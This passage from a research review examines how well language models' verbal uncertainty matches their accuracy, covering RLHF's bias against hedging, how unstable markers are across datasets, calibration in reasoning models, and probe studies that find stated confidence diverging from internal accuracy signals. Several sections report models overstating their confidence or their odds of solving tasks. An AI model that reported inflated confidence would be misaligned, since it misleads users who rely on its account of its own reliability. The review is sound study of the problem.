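Zhou and colleagues traced the models' reluctance to express doubt to training on human preferences (RLHF). They compared three versions of GPT-3: one trained only to predict text, one further trained on example responses, and one that also went through RLHF. The first two expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the RLHF version did the reverse. The chat versions of LLaMA 2 also expressed certainty more often than the versions trained only to predict text, but the chat versions had both kinds of further training, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

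RLHF usually relies on a reward model, a separate model that learns from human choices to score responses. The researchers used an open one from the OpenAssistant project to score differently worded answers about capital cities. Plain answers averaged 4.03, answers with strengtheners 0.82, and answers with weakeners −1.86. Training a chat model against these scores would teach it to leave markers out, and to use strengtheners rather than weakeners when it did include them, much as the nine models did.

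The human choices used to train the reward model showed a much smaller bias. In these public datasets, weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the texts that people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners were also slightly rarer in the chosen texts (2.72% against 2.95%). People therefore preferred answers without markers of either kind, and they disliked doubt more than certainty.

People may have rejected the hedged texts in these counts for their content rather than their hedging, because a writer or model with a weak answer may hedge more. *One Bias After Another* (2026) separates the two effects in reward models by adding an expression of uncertainty to an answer without changing its content. When the hedge was added to the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy at picking that answer fell by 22.6% on average. More recent reward models therefore still have a bias against hedging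 that the quality of the answers cannot explain. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, also cites later work that found a bias towards high-certainty responses in a language model trained directly on preference data, without a separate reward model.

The explanations from training text and human preferences are compatible. Answers on Stack Exchange contain about four times as many phrases of uncertainty as of certainty, so a model that imitated them would hedge a lot. The versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 trained only to predict text did use more phrases of uncertainty than of certainty. Imitation alone therefore cannot explain why chat models favour "I'm certain", but training on human preferences can.

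### Does a marker keep its meaning?

A model could use words differently from people and still be informative. If answers with "fairly certain" were right 70% of the time on every subject, a user could learn to read the phrase as 70%. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its seven datasets covered general knowledge, common sense, maths, medicine and law.

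The researchers asked each model to add one marker to every answer, and counted answers without one as a separate group. They measured how often answers with each marker were right on one part of a dataset. They then used that accuracy as the confidence for new answers with the same marker, first in the same dataset and then in the other six. For comparison, they also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage.

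| Model | ECE, same dataset | ECE, other datasets | ECE, stated percentage | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.086 | 0.118 | 0.076 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.077 | 0.172 | 0.128 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.089 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.079 | 0.236 | 0.218 | 0.12 |
| Average of all seven | 0.082 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 0.21 |

The last column shows how consistently markers keep the same order, from least to most accurate, when the dataset changes. It would be 1 if the order never changed and 0 if the orders were unrelated. The average is only 0.21, so a phrase that marks a model's more accurate answers in medicine may not do so in law.

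The low error within a dataset is only weak evidence that the words track what a model knows. Suppose a model attaches "fairly certain" to every answer and is right on 90% of questions in one dataset and 60% in another. Within each dataset, the phrase predicts accuracy perfectly (an ECE of 0), but the accuracy it predicts in one dataset is off by 0.30 in the other. In neither dataset does it help a user tell a right answer from a wrong one. Something like this seems to have happened in the study, because a marker's accuracy rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on each dataset (an average correlation of 0.76).

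The comparison with percentages also gives the markers an advantage, because Liu and colleagues fitted each marker's value to past answers but used the percentages as the models gave them. A similar correction would probably have improved the percentages. For GPT-4o, the uncorrected percentages already had a lower ECE than the markers, even within the same dataset.

Another way to turn a marker into a number is to use what people mean by it, as Tian and colleagues did with a fixed list of likelihood phrases. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings of 115 phrases from earlier psychology studies and used them to score answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, GPT-4o on GSM8K's maths problems, the AUROC was 0.41, so wrong answers tended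 to come with more confident words.

They then fitted new values to each model's own record of right and wrong answers, which raised that AUROC to about 0.6. On science questions, the fitted value of GPT-4o's "very likely" was 0.355, far below the human value of 0.853. The paper takes its title from this contrast, but the contrast may not be reliable. The fit used only 300 questions from each dataset. It gave "likely" a value of exactly 0 and two other phrases the same 0.355 as "very likely", so these values seem to have been estimated from very few answers.

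### Markers in current models

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, ran a similar test on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 11 datasets. They compared markers with consistency instead of accuracy. For each sentence in an answer, they sampled more answers to the same question and measured the share that did not contradict that sentence. A marker's value was the average share across the sentences containing it.

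Once again, the values were more reliable within a dataset than across datasets. For GPT-5, the average error in predicting a sentence's consistency from its marker was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its markers all had similar values. Within a typical dataset, the standard deviation of those values was only 8% of their average. If nearly every marker goes with the same consistency, predicting consistency is easy, but users learn little from which marker the model chose.

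The order of the markers seemed much more stable than in the 2025 study, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for GPT-5 and at least 0.68 for most models. But much of this stability came from counting "no marker" as a marker. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it held steady for the small Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, whether an answer has a hedge is more informative than which hedge it has. A user can reasonably treat "I think" as a reason to check an answer, but "probably" may not mark a safer answer than "possibly".

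A model can repeat the same mistake, so wording that matches its consistency may not match its accuracy. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had another model rate how decisive the wording of each reasoning step was, from 0 to 1. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average rating was 0.83 on competition maths, where the model got 63% of answers right, and 0.68 on a set of expert questions, where it got 6% right. Individual steps can be sound even when the final answer is wrong, so decisiveness did not have to fall as far as accuracy. But a user reading the reasoning would have seen only a modest change in tone between problems the model usually solved and problems it almost always got wrong.

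## Do newer models still overstate their confidence, and do they know better than they say?

The most favourable recent evidence comes from reasoning models, which may consider several answers or revisit earlier steps before answering. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and placed its confidence in one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

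Two of the sets contain short factual questions, on which long reasoning hardly changes accuracy. The table shows two of the pairs on TriviaQA.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (chat) | 72% | 0.129 | 0.769 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 73% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| GLM-4 (chat) | 81% | 0.084 | 0.675 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82% | 0.029 | 0.777 |

Better answers cannot explain these drops in ECE, though they could explain many of the step-by-step results from 2023. The Qwen chat model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence ranges, while the reasoning model used more of the scale, though it rarely went below 55%. Results were less encouraging on harder questions, with the reasoning models' AUROC only 0.54 to 0.59 on the non-maths part of SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. The published tables also give two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, identical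 figures on every dataset. This looks like a copying error, so up to six of the 36 comparisons may be wrong.

### Which part of the reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, using GPT-4.1 for the finer edits, and asked the model for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning the model could see | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
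| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without words of doubt such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration most, leaving ECE about as high as with no reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that models become less overconfident when the prompt asks for several guesses. Removing the words of doubt made the model more overconfident but raised its AUROC. It then stated either 95% or 65% almost every time, and most of the answers it rated 65% were wrong.

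Examples of this kind of reasoning could also improve chat models' calibration. With three in the prompt, GLM-4's expected calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

However, more reasoning does not always help. Yoon and colleagues found no reliable gain when they made models continue by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that deeper reasoning improved calibration while accuracy was still rising, but made models more overconfident once accuracy had levelled off. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) also reports that larger reasoning budgets increased overconfidence. Its models judged how confident experts are in statements about climate and health, and on this task looking up evidence helped far more than thinking for longer.

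### Recent models and a human volunteer

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested later commercial models on 200 private questions, in four groups of 50. The groups covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times. One human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and a minute per question.

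The last column of the table, calculated from the published accuracies, shows the Brier score a model would get if it stated its accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
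| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top three scores are practically tied, but more of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score came from accuracy. Compared with stating the same confidence for every answer, varying it improved the volunteer's score by 0.103, Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.040, so the volunteer's confidence was the most informative of the three. Some of this improvement requires no insight into individual answers, because anyone who recognises an unknowable question can state 25%.

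Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four groups of questions, so not all newer models overstate their confidence. Among its predecessors, the Brier score fell from 0.191 for Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5, which suggests steady improvement within that family. But five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models that scored better.

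GPT-5's results also suggest that the benefit of reasoning levels off. Its Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort, while its accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%.

Models from later in 2026 still differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six of them answer 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. When the models received only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90%. Its average was 98.5%, but the grader marked only 83% of its answers right. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 94.5% on the answers it rated at 90% or more, and 95% of those were right. The grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, so GPT-5.6-sol's true overconfidence may be smaller. *Which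 Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested models on the narrow task of guessing writers' ages and found that stated confidence was uninformative or misleading for five of six current models.

### Why difficulty matters

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis to suit the results. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but this average combines cases of overconfidence and underconfidence. GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on logic problems from a law school entrance test and got 36% right. On school science questions, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 stated 83% confidence and got 98% right.

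These tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval to change only the difficulty. A question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration then give the true probability:

$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

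Here *k* is the guess and *r* is the margin in years. *S*ᵢ is the probability that the person lives to age *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the probability that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. The researchers can therefore compare each stated confidence with a known probability, not just with whether the guess was right.

On the hardest questions, with a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability therefore rose by 82 percentage points, while stated confidence rose by only 46. If stated confidence rose linearly with the true probability between these two points, it would be too high when the true probability was below about 66% and too low above that.

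Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Confidence that responds too weakly to difficulty is enough to explain both overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. In the extreme case, a model that always states 80% confidence is overconfident on questions it gets right 60% of the time and underconfident on those it gets right 95% of the time. Whether a study finds overconfidence therefore depends partly on how hard its questions are for the models it tests.

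Reasoning models responded to difficulty better than chat models on LifeEval:

| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated and true | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The two groups guessed about equally well, so the difference is in their confidence. But some models may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of memorisation in about half of o3's answers and in 71% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Two Claude reasoning models showed almost none, and their ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063 were still lower than the 0.085 of GPT-4o, the best chat model. The reasoning models' advantage therefore seems real, but memorisation may have inflated it in the averages.

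It also did not extend to every task. In one test, the prompt presented a ready-made answer as the model's own earlier reply. 52% of these answers were right, but Claude Sonnet 4, one of the reasoning models, stated an average confidence of 96%, the highest of the 11 models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar weakness for answers that appear to be the model's own.

### Forecasts on open conjectures

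If overconfidence grows with difficulty, it should be large on unsolved research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. They told it to choose conjectures it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions, and to state a probability for each. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks.

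The researchers excluded eight problems that already had solutions and five with faulty statements. The model's forecasts for the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved only nine (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs.

| Forecast | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

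The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 from stating 10% every time. But they helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. A mathematician who tried only the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more would have found four of the nine solutions. With only nine successes, the AUROC is uncertain, and its rough 95% range is 0.52 to 0.91. Five of the nine also came from two groups of linked problems, so they are not independent.

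The prompt asked for 100 problems with at least even odds, which may have led the model to rate weaker candidates at just over 50%. Choosing problems by their forecasts also favours those whose chances the model overestimated, so its average overconfidence across all open problems could be smaller. Its forecasts should still have matched the results, however it chose the problems. The selection may also have made its ranking look worse by leaving out problems the model gave almost no chance.

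The other important difference from most studies is that the model forecast its success before attempting the problems, rather than rating finished answers. On 75 of the original 100 problems, it made partial progress but claimed no solution. Its forecasts were therefore far too optimistic, but it did not go on to present dozens of false proofs as solutions. The procedure helped, because a claim counted only after a separate copy of the model had checked it. The model was not asked for a new probability after each attempt, so the study cannot show how well it would have rated its finished work.

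*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) is a useful comparison because the models it tested did not choose their tasks. Every model overestimated its success on 1,140 short programming tasks, although most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this ranking, except in the Claude family.

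In another experiment, ten models worked on longer programming tasks and gave a new forecast after each step. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and reasoning models did no better than the others. Overconfidence therefore does not come only from forecasting in advance, and getting further into a task does not reliably correct it.

### Is the problem in knowing or in reporting?

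A model might state the wrong confidence because it has no better estimate, or because it has one and does not use it. To find out which, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They often fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers that predicts, for example, whether an answer will be right. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

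Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They sampled 50 answers to each question to measure how often the model got it right, then fitted one probe to predict this accuracy and another to predict stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. The two probes' directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

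Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains the information but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it. They also raised or lowered stated confidence by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations. Using the accuracy probe to set the size of this change for each question reduced Mistral's ECE on maths problems from 0.351 to 0.033.

This shows that activations contain useful information about accuracy, but not that the model knows its accuracy in any fuller sense. The researchers trained the probe on a record of the model's right and wrong answers, which the model doesn't have when it states its confidence. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and probes with unrelated directions can still make similar predictions.

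Miao and Ungar also report that the two signals pointed in opposing directions when a single prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, and they attribute this to interference from reasoning. But that prompt asked for the confidence first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything. The result therefore does not contradict Yoon and colleagues, whose models stated their confidence after reasoning.

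In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, researchers at Google DeepMind examined when a model computes the confidence number it states. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, and also tested Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small (24 billion parameters). The prompt contained a question and the model's answer, followed by a request for its confidence. A language model processes text in order, so at the line break after the answer it has not yet processed the request.

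The activations at that line break influenced the confidence the model later stated. Copying them from a high-confidence question into a low-confidence one raised the stated confidence, and copying them in the other direction lowered it. When the model stated its confidence, preventing it from attending to the question and answer had little effect. With a short prompt, preventing it from attending to the line break changed the stated number about 21% of the time, roughly twice as often as in a control. This suggests that the model forms an assessment as it finishes the answer and retrieves that assessment later, though the paper does not rule out other mechanisms.

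Several measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Yet stated confidence was slightly worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75), so it may partly reflect something other than accuracy. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a later study by Kumaran, the lead researcher, in which stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would stand by an answer or withhold it than whether the answer was right.

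Miao and Ungar had models read a problem and rate their chance of solving it, without actually solving it, while the DeepMind researchers had them rate an answer already in the prompt. That difference may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about how much stated confidence reflects the model's own assessment.

Other work gives limited support for a gap between a model's activations and its stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe trained only on TriviaQA was better calibrated than the stated confidence of two open reasoning models on other factual questions. One of them, a Qwen model, had an ECE of 0.661 on the SimpleQA dataset. On maths problems, the probe still ranked answers well, but its probabilities were no longer accurate. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that probes had a large advantage over signals from a model's output, such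 as P(True), only on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions. On three other datasets, P(True) did about as well.

These results may not carry over to the largest models. Researchers outside the companies cannot read the activations of Claude, GPT or the main Gemini models, and Miao and Ungar leave open whether their finding holds for models with more than 8 billion parameters. Larger models may represent accuracy and confidence differently, and their stated confidence can be much better. Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence separated its right and wrong answers well on the 200 private questions, so it must track accuracy more closely than Miao and Ungar's account of small models would suggest.

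The conjecture forecasts may have a different cause. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a full proof. That looks more like misjudging the mathematics than failing to report a better estimate.
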